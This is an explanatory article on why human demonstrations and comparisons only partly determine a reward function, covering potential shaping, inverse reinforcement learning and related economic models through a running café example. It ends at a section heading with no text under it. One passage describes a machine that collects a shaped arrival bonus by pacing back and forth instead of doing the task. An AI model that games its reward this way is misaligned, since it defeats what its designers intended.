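# Partial identifiability in reward learning: what human choices and feedback can and cannot reveal about intended objectives

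## What it means for a reward function to be only partly recoverable

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what a person wants from what they do or which of two options they say they prefer. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of an activity. A computer system can then look for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Researchers learn the rule from such evidence because writing it by hand is hard for most real tasks.

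Human choices and feedback usually fit more than one reward function. Collecting more data often does not help, because the competing reward functions predict exactly the same data. A quantity is partially identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind would still leave several values possible, and the reward function is partially identifiable for most kinds of data in use. The idea is familiar from everyday life, since people can have several different reasons for doing the same thing, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

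How much partial recoverability matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between wanting a machine to copy a skilled person, which doesn't require knowing the person's true reasons, and wanting to know the person's preferences. In the second case, a reward function that produces the right behaviour is still wrong if it misstates those preferences.

### Decisions in sequence

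The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which divides time into periods. In each period, the world starts in some state, the agent (a person or a machine) takes an action, and the world moves to the next state. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

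A small example is enough for most purposes. A person is either at home or in a café, and in each period can stay or switch. Staying always keeps the person where they are, and switching always moves them to the other place. Here are two reward functions for this person.

| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Go from home to the café | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in the café | 1 | 0 |
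| Leave the café for home | 0 | −10 |

The return of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. With a discount of 0.9, a reward counts in full now, at 0.9 of its size one period later, and at 0.81 two periods later. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

The policy "go to the café and stay there" is optimal under reward 1. A person already in the café collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A person at home collects nothing on the way and reaches the café one period later, so home is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. In problems of this kind, a policy is optimal if deviating for a single period and then returning to it never gives a higher total. Leaving the café gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 1.9 less than staying. Waiting at home also gives 8.1, which is 0.9 less than going.

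Under reward 2, staying in the café gives a reward of 0, so the café is worth 0. The trip there from home gives a reward of 9, so home is worth 9. Leaving the café gives −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9, and waiting at home gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The optimal policy is therefore the same as under reward 1, and so are the losses from deviating, 1.9 in the café and 0.9 at home.

Each of those losses is the negative of the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average value in that state. Under an optimal policy, the best action therefore has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage. Regret is the return an agent loses by following some policy instead of the best one for the true reward. A person who never leaves home has a regret of 9 under either reward.

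So the two rewards give the same best actions and the same loss for each mistake. But under reward 1 the person values time in the café, while under reward 2 the person values arriving, gets nothing from sitting there, and stays only because the penalty for leaving is larger than the reward for arriving again. The actions and losses match because reward 2 is reward 1 after potential shaping, which adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Here the potential is 10 for the café and 0 for home.

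### Demonstrations and comparisons

Most reward learning relies on two kinds of data, demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations are records of a person acting, and inferring a reward function from them is called inverse reinforcement learning. Comparisons record which of two trajectories, or courses of events, a person judges to be better.

The essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* stresses that reward functions are not directly observable in any type of data, so every method has to assume something about how a person's reward produces what the person does or says. This assumption is called the behavioural model. The simplest model assumes the person always chooses a best action. Boltzmann rationality relaxes this and assumes the person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled value. For comparisons, the common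 choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one trajectory to another a logistic function of the difference in their returns.

Once a model is in place, each piece of data becomes a condition that the true reward must meet. The feasible set is the set of all reward functions that meet every condition. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define this set for several kinds of feedback. If an expert's policy is optimal, the feasible rewards are those under which no policy has a higher return than the expert's. If a person who makes no errors judges trajectory A no better than trajectory B, the feasible rewards are those under which A's return is no higher than B's. With several pieces of feedback, the feasible set is the intersection of the sets for each piece, so more feedback can shrink it but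 never enlarge it.

In the café the whole set fits on one line. Let w be the reward for waiting at home, g for going to the café, c for sitting in it and b for going back home. Repeating the calculation above with letters in place of numbers, "go and stay" is optimal exactly when

w ≤ 0.1g + 0.9c  and  b ≤ 1.9c − 0.9g.

Two inequalities on four unknown numbers leave infinitely many possible rewards, including Rewards 1 and 2. A third possible reward assigns −1 to each period that ends at home and 0 to every other period. It describes a person who has no interest in the café and just wants to be out of the house.

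A comparison can shrink this region. Suppose we ask the person whether they would rather spend one period sitting in the café or at home, each taken by itself. If they strictly prefer the café, c is greater than w. That rules out reward 2, where both are 0, but leaves reward 1 and the reward for getting out of the house. Repeating the question, however many times, won't distinguish between those two.

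Learning the whole feasible set of rewards is a fairly recent aim. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) seeks the full set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations instead of a single most likely one. It uses several imperfect demonstrators, allows each some slack, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the resulting conditions.

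### When ambiguity is harmless

An invariance is a change to the reward function that leaves some quantity unchanged, such as the optimal policy or a person's answers to a set of comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) builds a general account on this idea by treating a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same class when f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data from that source, a learner can determine which class contains the true reward but cannot narrow it down further.

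The same construction applies to the use of the learnt reward. Let g be the function that turns a reward into whatever the user needs, such as an optimal policy. Any reward with the same value of g as the true reward will serve equally well, and the set of such rewards is the ambiguity tolerance of that use. The data are good enough for that use when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), meaning that all the rewards that fit the data give the same result.

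To apply this test to the café, suppose a machine will choose actions for the person in the same two places. Every reward that strictly satisfies both inequalities recommends going to the café and staying, so the machine can use any of them without knowing whether the person values sitting or arriving. If either inequality holds with equality, two actions tie and the reward gives no single recommendation.

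Now suppose a friend can choose where the person starts the day. Under reward 1, starting in the café is worth 10 and starting at home is worth 9. Under reward 2, starting at home is still worth 9, but starting in the café is worth 0 because the person misses the reward for arriving there. The friend has the same demonstrations and feasible set as the machine, but cannot tell which start is better because the friend is using them for a different decision.

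Lazzati and Metelli object that this test only returns yes or no. A use fails if even one feasible reward disagrees with the others, whether the disagreement matters a great deal or hardly at all. They instead assign each use a loss, which measures how bad a given choice would be if a given reward were the true one. For planning, this loss is the regret. In the friend's case, the loss from choosing home is 1 if reward 1 is true, and the loss from choosing the café is 9 if reward 2 is true. The strict test treats these two errors alike. They also point out that, outside simple cases, it is difficult to verify that all feasible rewards are equivalent for the use at hand. Both points seem fair, but the strict test has one advantage over a loss, which is that when a use passes, nobody has to decide how large an error is acceptable.

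### Three sources of doubt

A learner can be unsure of a person's reward for reasons that have little to do with each other, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes there is too little data. An observer who has seen the person walk to the café once, but not what happened next, has no evidence about whether the person stays. Watching on more days will provide that evidence. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by working in the limit of infinite data, and Lazzati and Metelli first define their feasible sets for exactly known policies and dynamics, then estimate them from samples. A feasible set in this sense therefore contains the reward functions that remain possible even with unlimited data.

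The remaining uncertainty is the part that data of the given kind could never resolve, as with rewards 1 and 2. Another year of watching the person go to the café and stay there would not distinguish them, but a different kind of question or a different environment might. For a range of small layouts, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) computed what fraction of a disk of possible rewards satisfied every condition that the feedback imposed. Some layouts left only a thin wedge, while others left a much larger region, typically those where the optimal trajectories looked alike in the features that determine the reward. The paper attributes the difference to the layout, not the amount of feedback. These are toy environments with rewards simple enough to plot on a disk, so the sizes will not carry over to realistic tasks, but the mechanism is the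 same as in the café example.

The remaining possibility is that the learner has the wrong model of the person. Suppose that sitting in the café gives a reward of 1 per period, the walk there gives −1, everything else gives 0, and the person looks only one step ahead. The person never goes, because staying at home gives a higher immediate reward than walking. An observer who assumes the person is far-sighted, with a discount of 0.9, concludes that staying at home is at least as good as going. But under the true reward and that discount, going has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and staying at home has a value of 0. The true reward is therefore outside the observer's feasible set, and further observation will only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

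Errors of this sort, called misspecification, are normal. Skalse and Abate note that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a person who discounts the future exponentially and is indifferent to risk, while a large behavioural literature suggests that people discount hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk. They do not expect any model to be free of such errors. They find that the standard models are robust to some kinds of slight error, but that a slightly wrong assumption about the discount factor or transition dynamics can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

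### An older precedent

Economists and philosophers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. If a person prefers the café to the park and the park to home, that ranking fits utilities of 10, 9 and 0 as well as it fits 10, 1 and 0. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

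The method is to offer the person a choice between the park for certain and a gamble that yields the café with probability p and home otherwise. If the person is indifferent when p is 0.7, the park's utility is seven tenths of the way from home's to the café's. Choices between such gambles, or lotteries, determine the whole utility function except for its unit and zero point, which are conventions, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Neither convention affects choices between lotteries, so the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting those choices.

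Sequential decisions leave more of the reward function undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries over whole trajectories determine the return up to a unit and a zero point, as in the older theory, but the same return can be divided among the individual steps in different ways. Suppose the person starts at home, goes to the café, sits for one period, comes back and stays home. Reward 1 gives this outing a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Reward 2 gives it 9 − 0.81 × 10, which is also 0.9. The two returns agree for every trajectory that begins at home, so someone who always starts there could answer any number of questions about lotteries over whole trajectories without revealing whether they enjoy the café or only the arrival.

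## The first proofs that optimal behaviour does not fix a reward (1994–2002)

Economists and computer scientists discovered separately that a person's choices do not determine a unique reward function. The economist John Rust stated the result in 1994 for models of people who make decisions over many periods. In machine learning, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved it in 1999 while studying how to train machines faster. Their proof is only a few lines long, and it explains where Reward 2 in the café example came from.

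### Changes to a reward that are safe everywhere

A machine that gets its only reward at the end of a long task learns slowly. Designers therefore add small rewards for progress, which is called shaping. The machine may then collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. For example, Reward 1 gives 1 for each period of sitting in the café. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every arrival. Sitting there for good is still worth 10, but leaving, coming straight back and then sitting is worth 0.9 × (3 + 9) = 10.8. Repeating this is worth even more, so the best plan is now to walk back and forth all day.

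Ng, Harada and Russell asked which additions can never have this effect. Their answer was potential shaping. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the reward for a step from s to s′ becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. To see why this is safe, follow a course of events through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

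[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the matching term in the third, and so on. After n periods only −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left, and the last term goes to zero as n grows. Every return from s₀ therefore shifts by exactly −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best and every other policy falls short of it by as much as before. The terms cancel along each path separately, however likely that path is, so the result holds for any transition dynamics.

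In the café example, home has a potential of 0 and the café a potential of 10, so going to the café adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Sitting there adds 9 − 10 = −1, leaving adds 0 − 10 = −10, and waiting at home adds nothing. Adding these terms to Reward 1 gives exactly Reward 2. Returns from the café drop by 10 and returns from home stay the same, which is why the value of the café differs between the two rewards but the value of home does not.

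Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that for any added term without this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which the addition changes the best behaviour. An arrival bonus of 2 is an example. With Reward 1, it does not change the best behaviour, because leaving and returning is worth 0.9 × (2 + 9) = 9.9, slightly less than sitting. For someone who enjoys the café half as much, sitting for good is worth 5, but leaving and returning is worth 0.9 × (2 + 4.5) = 5.85, so the same bonus produces pacing. A designer who knows neither the environment nor the original reward can therefore rely only on potential shaping to preserve the best behaviour.

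The converse covers additions that must leave optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. In one known environment, many other changes to the reward also preserve it. For example, subtracting 5 from the reward when the person leaves the café keeps "go and stay" optimal under Reward 1. Skalse and colleagues later worked out the full set of such changes for each task.

The theorem gave designers a family of extra rewards that are safe to add because they never change which behaviour is optimal. For the same reason, someone inferring a reward from optimal behaviour can never tell whether that reward has been shaped in this way.

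### From an observed policy to a set of inequalities

Ng and Russell took up the backwards problem a year later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Control theorists had studied a version of it since Rudolf Kalman posed it for simple linear systems in 1964. Ng and Russell hoped to use it to teach machines skills from examples and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They began by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

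They simplified the problem by letting the reward depend only on the state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) set out the derivation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. Let r list the unknown reward of each state, and let P* be the matrix of transition probabilities when the person takes the observed action in every state. The value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so v = r + γP*v, where v lists the state values and γ is the discount factor. Solving for v gives v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.

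Since the reward for being in a state is the same whatever the person does there, an action matters only through where it leads. The observed policy is therefore optimal exactly when no alternative action a leads, on average, to more valuable states: P*v ≥ Pₐv in every state. Putting in the formula for v gives

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

The unknown rewards appear in the theorem only in weighted sums, so a computer can search the whole set quickly with linear programming. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field in The Gradient, gives this as the reason the theorem mattered.

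In the café example, let x be the reward for a period that starts at home and y the reward for a period that starts in the café. Under "go and stay", the café is worth 10y and home is worth x + 9y. Going to the café has to be at least as good as waiting at home, so 10y ≥ x + 9y, which simplifies to y ≥ x. The condition for staying in the café is the same, so the person's behaviour reveals only that the café is at least as good as home.

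Giving every state the same reward, such as zero, satisfies the inequalities in any environment, because both sides are then equal. All policies are optimal under such a reward, so it fits the person who goes to the café no better than someone who never leaves the house or someone who paces between the two. Researchers call these rewards degenerate. They are the extreme case of a broader ambiguity. The sum of any two solutions is also a solution. So is any positive multiple of a solution, which means we cannot infer from optimal behaviour how strongly the person feels.

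### Picking one answer

Ng and Russell needed a single reward function, so they added two criteria. The first was to maximise the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. They capped the size of the rewards so that this sum couldn't grow without limit. The second was a penalty subtracted from the sum, equal to λ times the total of the absolute rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states.

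In the café example, the gap is y − x in each of the two states, so these criteria select the rewards that maximise 2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|). If rewards may run from −1 to 1, the solution is 1 for the café and −1 for home whenever λ is below 2. Above 2, the penalty outweighs the gap and the solution is the all-zero reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem of this type has such a threshold, and they search for a λ just below it. They also let the analyst rule out negative rewards from the start, which changes the solution in this example to 1 for the café and 0 for home.

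So one analyst concludes that the person dislikes being at home as much as they like the café, and another concludes that they are indifferent to home. Both watched the same behaviour, and they disagree only because they allowed different ranges of rewards. The margin criterion has a similar problem. It in effect assumes that people have strong preferences, but somebody who only slightly prefers the café will also go there every time. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell noted that other useful heuristics may exist.

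The criteria can still work well. Zhu and colleagues tested them on a 16 by 16 grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. They gave the program the optimal policy for a known reward. The reward it recovered had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where a random guess would score about 0, and its optimal policy matched the original in 94% of the squares. The mismatch in the remaining squares is probably due to ties, which the inequalities permit. This is encouraging, but the test was possible only because the true reward was known. Zhu and colleagues have psychology and neuroscience in mind, where researchers are trying to find the reward behind an animal's or a person's behaviour and have no known reward to compare their answer with.

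The all-zero reward can also appear even when the penalty is not too high. Zhu and colleagues describe an expert who chases one target after another, as in the computer game Snake. Over the whole record, the expert moves in contradictory directions from the same square, so a program that fits a single reward to all of it is likely to return zero everywhere. To avoid this, they split the record where the target changes and fit a separate reward to each piece.

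Ng and Russell described another algorithm for cases where the analyst has only sample trajectories and not the whole policy. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, such as a car's speed, then repeatedly adjusts the weights to widen the gap between the expert's return and the returns of policies that the computer has generated. The analyst must also choose the features, and a motive that isn't among them can't get any weight. The general approach is still current. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, presents a version in which the observed action should beat each alternative by one full unit, with a penalty for any shortfall. The all-zero reward therefore incurs a penalty, but the one-unit margin is again the analyst's choice.

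Ng and Russell wanted the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient. Copying a policy is enough while circumstances stay the same. A reward should also guide a machine when they change, but the economists had already found that this is when the ambiguity causes trouble.

### Choices over time in economics

Economists often want to predict how untried policies would affect, for example, schooling, fertility or retirement. One tool for this is the dynamic discrete choice model, in which a person picks one option from a fixed list in each period. The payoff from each option has a part that depends on circumstances the economist can see and a random part, the preference shock, that only the person sees. The person knows the true transition probabilities and picks the option with the highest total value, including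 the discounted value of what follows. Because the shocks are hidden from the economist, the choices look partly random.

An economist who knows how the shocks are distributed can turn the frequencies of choices into differences in value, using a method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993. If the shocks follow a common distribution called the Gumbel, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. If a person in the café stays nine times for every time they leave, then the value of staying is log 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than the value of leaving, in units set by the size of the shocks. The method recovers only differences, because adding 10 to both values would not change the person's choices.

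If there were only one period, a difference in value would be a difference in reward. Over several periods, it also includes differences in future rewards. The person may stay because sitting in the café is pleasant now, or because it's good to be there when the next period starts, and the choice frequencies depend only on the total. Rust had stated that models of this kind are in general not identified. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that the economist has to supply the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the payoffs of one reference option both now and in the future. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other options then fits the data, but different assumptions lead to a different set that fits the same data perfectly.

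Without an assumption about the future of the reference option, the economist can still recover, but only the difference in value between two plans. The first plan is to take some option today, the reference option tomorrow and the best options after that. The second is to take the reference option on both days and then the best options. Magnac and Thesmar also found that two common assumptions, that the decisions end at a known date and that one option is irreversible, do not solve the problem. A pair of situations can help if the difference between the two plans is the same in both but the prospects differ. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the weight the person gives to the future, so the economist can work out the discount factor. If the population contains two types of people whom the economist cannot tell apart, even less can be recovered, and the behaviour of one type is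 almost arbitrary.

### What a reference action does, and what a false one does

Moving the café to the top of a hill shows how a reference action works. The person's true reward is 1 for a period of sitting in the café, −1.9 for the climb and 0 for everything else. The café is still worth 10, and home is now worth −1.9 + 9 = 7.1, so the person still goes and stays. Waiting at home for a period loses 0.71, and leaving the café loses 3.61. Suppose the shocks are too small to matter in these sums, but over an unlimited record they cause enough exceptions to this behaviour for an economist to measure both losses.

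Four unknown rewards and two measurements leave one free number per state, which the economist can settle by fixing the reward of one action in each state. Say the first economist assumes that waiting at home and walking home from the café both give 0. Waiting is then worth 0.9 times the value of home, and it is also worth 0.71 less than home, so home must be worth 7.1. Walking back is worth 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39, so the café is worth 6.39 + 3.61 = 10. Sitting therefore gives 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 and the climb gives 7.1 − 0.9 × 10 = −1.9, so the economist has recovered the true reward exactly.

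A second economist assumes instead that walking gives 0 in both directions, which is correct only for the way down. The same arithmetic now makes the café worth 19 and home worth 17.1.

| Step | True reward | Second economist's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at home | 0 | 1 |
| Climb to the café | −1.9 | 0 |
| Sit in the café | 1 | 1.9 |
| Walk back home | 0 | 0 |

Both columns give losses of 0.71 and 3.61, so observing this person further in the same setting could not reveal the mistake. Someone who considers only the current period would also behave this way if their rewards were −0.71 for waiting, −3.61 for leaving and 0 for the other two steps. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the general point that for every model of a forward-looking person, there is a model of someone who considers only the current period that predicts the same behaviour.

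Suppose the café starts closing early, with a 50% chance at the end of each period that everyone inside has to go home. A visit is now actually worth 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … ≈ 1.82 on arrival, or 1.64 when setting out. This is less than the 1.9 lost on the climb, so the person stays at home. The second economist believes that a period at home is worth 1, so that, relative to staying home, the walk loses 1 and each period in the café gains 0.9. Under those beliefs, a visit gains 0.9 × 1.82 ≈ 1.64 on arrival, or 1.47 when setting out. This is more than the 1 lost on the walk, so the second economist wrongly predicts that the person will keep going to the café.

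This is consistent with the theorem that potential shaping is safe in every environment. The second economist's reward is a shaped version of the true one, with potentials of −10 for home and −9 for the café, but only while the café keeps its old hours. Under those hours, sitting always led to another period in the café, so the shaping term was 0.9 × (−9) + 9 = 0.9, which turned a reward of 1 into 1.9. When sitting ends with the person at home, the term should be 0.9 × (−10) + 9 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping makes this adjustment because it depends on the state the person actually reaches, whereas the economist's model uses a single reward for sitting, calculated under the old hours, wherever it leads.

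### One model under two names

For years, economists and computer scientists worked on the same problem with little common vocabulary. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the economists' model with Gumbel shocks is equivalent to maximum entropy, a standard machine-learning model of noisy experts in which the person gets a bonus for varying their actions. Economists attribute the variation to hidden shocks, while computer scientists attribute it to the bonus. Averaging over the shocks and optimising with the bonus give the same formula for the value of a state, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the action values. When the units match, no one can use a record of states and actions to distinguish the two models.

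In this shared model, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. Ng, Harada and Russell's potentials and the economists' reference payoffs are therefore the same missing information, one number for each state. Kang calls fixing a reference action a normalisation and not a restriction, because the model can still represent any pattern of preferences over actions. Fixing a reference action doesn't limit how well the model fits the data, but the second economist's prediction failed because the assumption was also a false claim about how the person feels about hills.

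*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* draws the line more usefully.

This 2025 paper proves that any reward that fits the behaviour gives the right difference in value between two policies, as long as the transition dynamics and the discount stay the same. Recovering the exact reward matters when either changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

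The paper also gives a simple method for recovering a reward. It starts from the short-sighted explanation, in which the person ignores the future and each action's reward is the logarithm of how often they take it. It then finds the one set of potentials that makes this reward satisfy the analyst's chosen normalisation. The analyst can fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of the reward of a single reference action. This helps when people rarely take the reference action, which leaves little data for estimating its value. In the paper's experiments, the method was more stable in such cases than an earlier one that depended on a single action.

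A normalisation is safest when somebody can check it. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the reference action was replacement, and the modeller could specify its payoff in advance from the cost of a new engine. The 2025 paper suggests a medical equivalent, in which the modeller measures the average reward in each state from separate records of how patients fared under standard care. This requires that the outcome in the records is what the doctors were trying to achieve.

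## Noisy behaviour and observation in several environments (2007–2026)

A person who always takes the best action never reveals how strong their preferences are. Most people are less consistent. If they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of a mistake shows an observer how much it matters to them.

### What mistakes reveal

Economists were already recovering differences in value from choice frequencies in the 1990s. In machine learning, Ramachandran and Amir built a similar idea into a Bayesian method in 2007. They used Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). The inverse temperature β measures how reliable the person is. When β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always taking the best action.

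If one of two actions is worth g more than the other, the person takes the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)). Under Reward 1, switching at home is worth 0.9 more than staying, so with a β of 1 the person switches 71% of the time. In the café, staying is worth 1.9 more than leaving, so they stay 87% of the time. For somebody who enjoys the café twice as much, switching at home is worth 1.8 more than staying, so they switch 86% of the time, whereas a perfect expert would behave identically at either level of enjoyment.

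The observer reverses this calculation, dividing the logarithm of the odds (71 to 29), which is 0.9, by an assumed β to get the gap in value. An observer who assumes that β is 0.5 infers a gap of 1.8 and concludes that the person's preference for the café is twice as strong as it really is. More data won't correct this, because the probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap. Someone with a strong preference who chooses carelessly can therefore produce the same record as someone with a weak preference who chooses carefully.

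The error is often harmless because it multiplies every difference in reward by the same factor, so the best actions stay the best. It matters when someone weighs the inferred reward against something measured in other units, such as the bus fare to the café or another person's wishes. Most of the theory avoids the problem by treating the temperature as known. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* sets the noise scale to 1 and folds the scale into the reward.

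Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy model in 2008. In the version that later theory uses, the bonus for varying one's actions has a weight λ that corresponds to 1/β. The model differs slightly from the Boltzmann-rational one above, in which the person values each action as if they would behave perfectly from the next period on. The maximum-entropy person allows for their own later variation. With Reward 1 and a λ of 1, this difference cuts the café's lead in value over home from 1 to 0.76, and the person switches when at home 67% of the time instead of 71%.

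### From frequencies to a reward

For a maximum-entropy person, let V(s) be the value of a state and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there. Their policy is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where E averages over the possible next states. Putting this in and solving for the reward gives

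r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

With enough data, the observer knows the policy and the transition dynamics, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any choice of V, the formula returns a reward under which the observed policy is optimal and V gives the value of each state. No other rewards fit, so the reward is determined up to potential shaping, averaged over the next state.

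Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns and the measurements. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action frequencies in each state add up to one, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent measurements, which leaves n free numbers. In the café, a noisy expert turns the two inequalities into equations, and the free numbers are those the economists fixed with a reference action.

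The theorem applies to every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, so the model can explain anyone's behaviour. A reward function will also perfectly fit the behaviour of someone who goes to the café out of habit, or because they misremember what it's like. The fit is therefore no evidence that the person is pursuing that reward.

Some methods implicitly choose values for the free numbers. Cao and colleagues point out that a common form of maximum-entropy learning in effect gives all states the same value, which amounts to assuming that the person ignores the future. The method can still reproduce what the person does, but the reward it learns is a poor predictor of what they would do in other environments.

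Better statistical guarantees don't remove this ambiguity either. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. However, they measured error by how much it worsens the fit. A change in the weights that leaves the fit unchanged counts as no error, so the guarantee covers only the part of the reward that behaviour reveals. They also extended the identifiability results to infinite sets of states and actions, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to toy examples.

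### When the leftover ambiguity does harm

Reward 1 and Reward 2 give the same best action and the same loss from each mistake as long as the environment doesn't change. Suppose a program learns a reward that depends only on the state and the action, and a machine then uses it in an environment where the actions' effects at home are swapped, so "switch" leaves the machine where it is and "stay" takes it to the café. In the café, both actions work as before.

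| Action | Now leads to | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" at home | Café | 0 | 0 |
| "Switch" at home | Home | 0 | 9 |
| "Stay" in the café | Café | 1 | 0 |
| "Switch" in the café | Home | 0 | −10 |

A machine with Reward 1 chooses "stay" at home, goes to the café and sits there. A machine with Reward 2 keeps choosing "switch" at home, collecting 9 each time for a total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, and never reaches the café. If it starts in the café, it leaves, because −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71 is better than the 0 it gets for sitting. If Reward 1 is what the person wants, the second machine delivers nothing, so its regret is 9 from home and 10 from the café.

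The harm arises because Reward 2, like the second economist's reward for sitting, ties to an action a bonus that came from the café's higher potential. If the reward also depends on the next state, the machine gets the 9 for arriving at the café, whichever action takes it there. In the rewired house, "switch" then gives 0 and "stay" gives 9, so the machine goes to the café and the harm disappears.

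Even with the reward written in this richer form, a learner can't tell whether the 9 belongs to the action or to the arrival, because every "switch" from home in the original layout ended in the café. The learner has to assume one or watch the person somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues later proved a general theorem about such transfers to new dynamics.

### Watching the same person somewhere else

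The rewired house would also be a good place to find out which reward is right. A person with Reward 1 would mostly choose "stay" at home, and a person with the state-and-action version of Reward 2 would almost always choose "switch".

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. They assumed a perfect expert and a reward that depends only on the state. Even then, no experiment can determine the reward's unit or zero point, or rule out the all-zero reward. Amin and Singh regarded these ambiguities as superficial and set out to remove the rest.

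If the observer can build any environment from a fixed list of states, a short procedure is enough. The observer pairs up the states and lets the person stay in one state or move to the other. Each choice eliminates one candidate for the best state, and all the pairs fit into a single environment, so every round halves the list. The same method finds the worst state. Then, in each remaining state, the person chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds, halving the range each time, until the person is close to indifferent. This is the lottery method of von Neumann and Morgenstern, except that the observer builds the lottery into the environment instead of asking about it.

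The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, the procedure needs about 21 environments.

Few observers can change an environment freely, so Amin and Singh also considered one who can only add walls to a maze. Their greedy algorithm chooses the maze where the person's least informative response would reduce the volume of the feasible set the most. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They measured the largest error on any square and averaged it over 20 simulations.

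With a single maze, the best result from 100 random layouts and a range of settings was an error above 5. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy algorithm, the error was 0.27. The better of two ways of choosing 25 mazes at random left an error of 0.97, which the greedy algorithm had reached after 16 mazes. An error of 0.97 is about the size of a small reward, so a learner with that error could miss one of the five squares altogether, while an error of 0.27 is small enough for the learner to tell a 1 from a 0.

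These results require the person to work out the best route through every new maze, without mistakes, and to want the same things in all of them. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), aims to find rewards that generalise to new tasks, and notes that letting a human and a machine cooperate in one environment does not resolve the ambiguity.

### Why two environments can be enough

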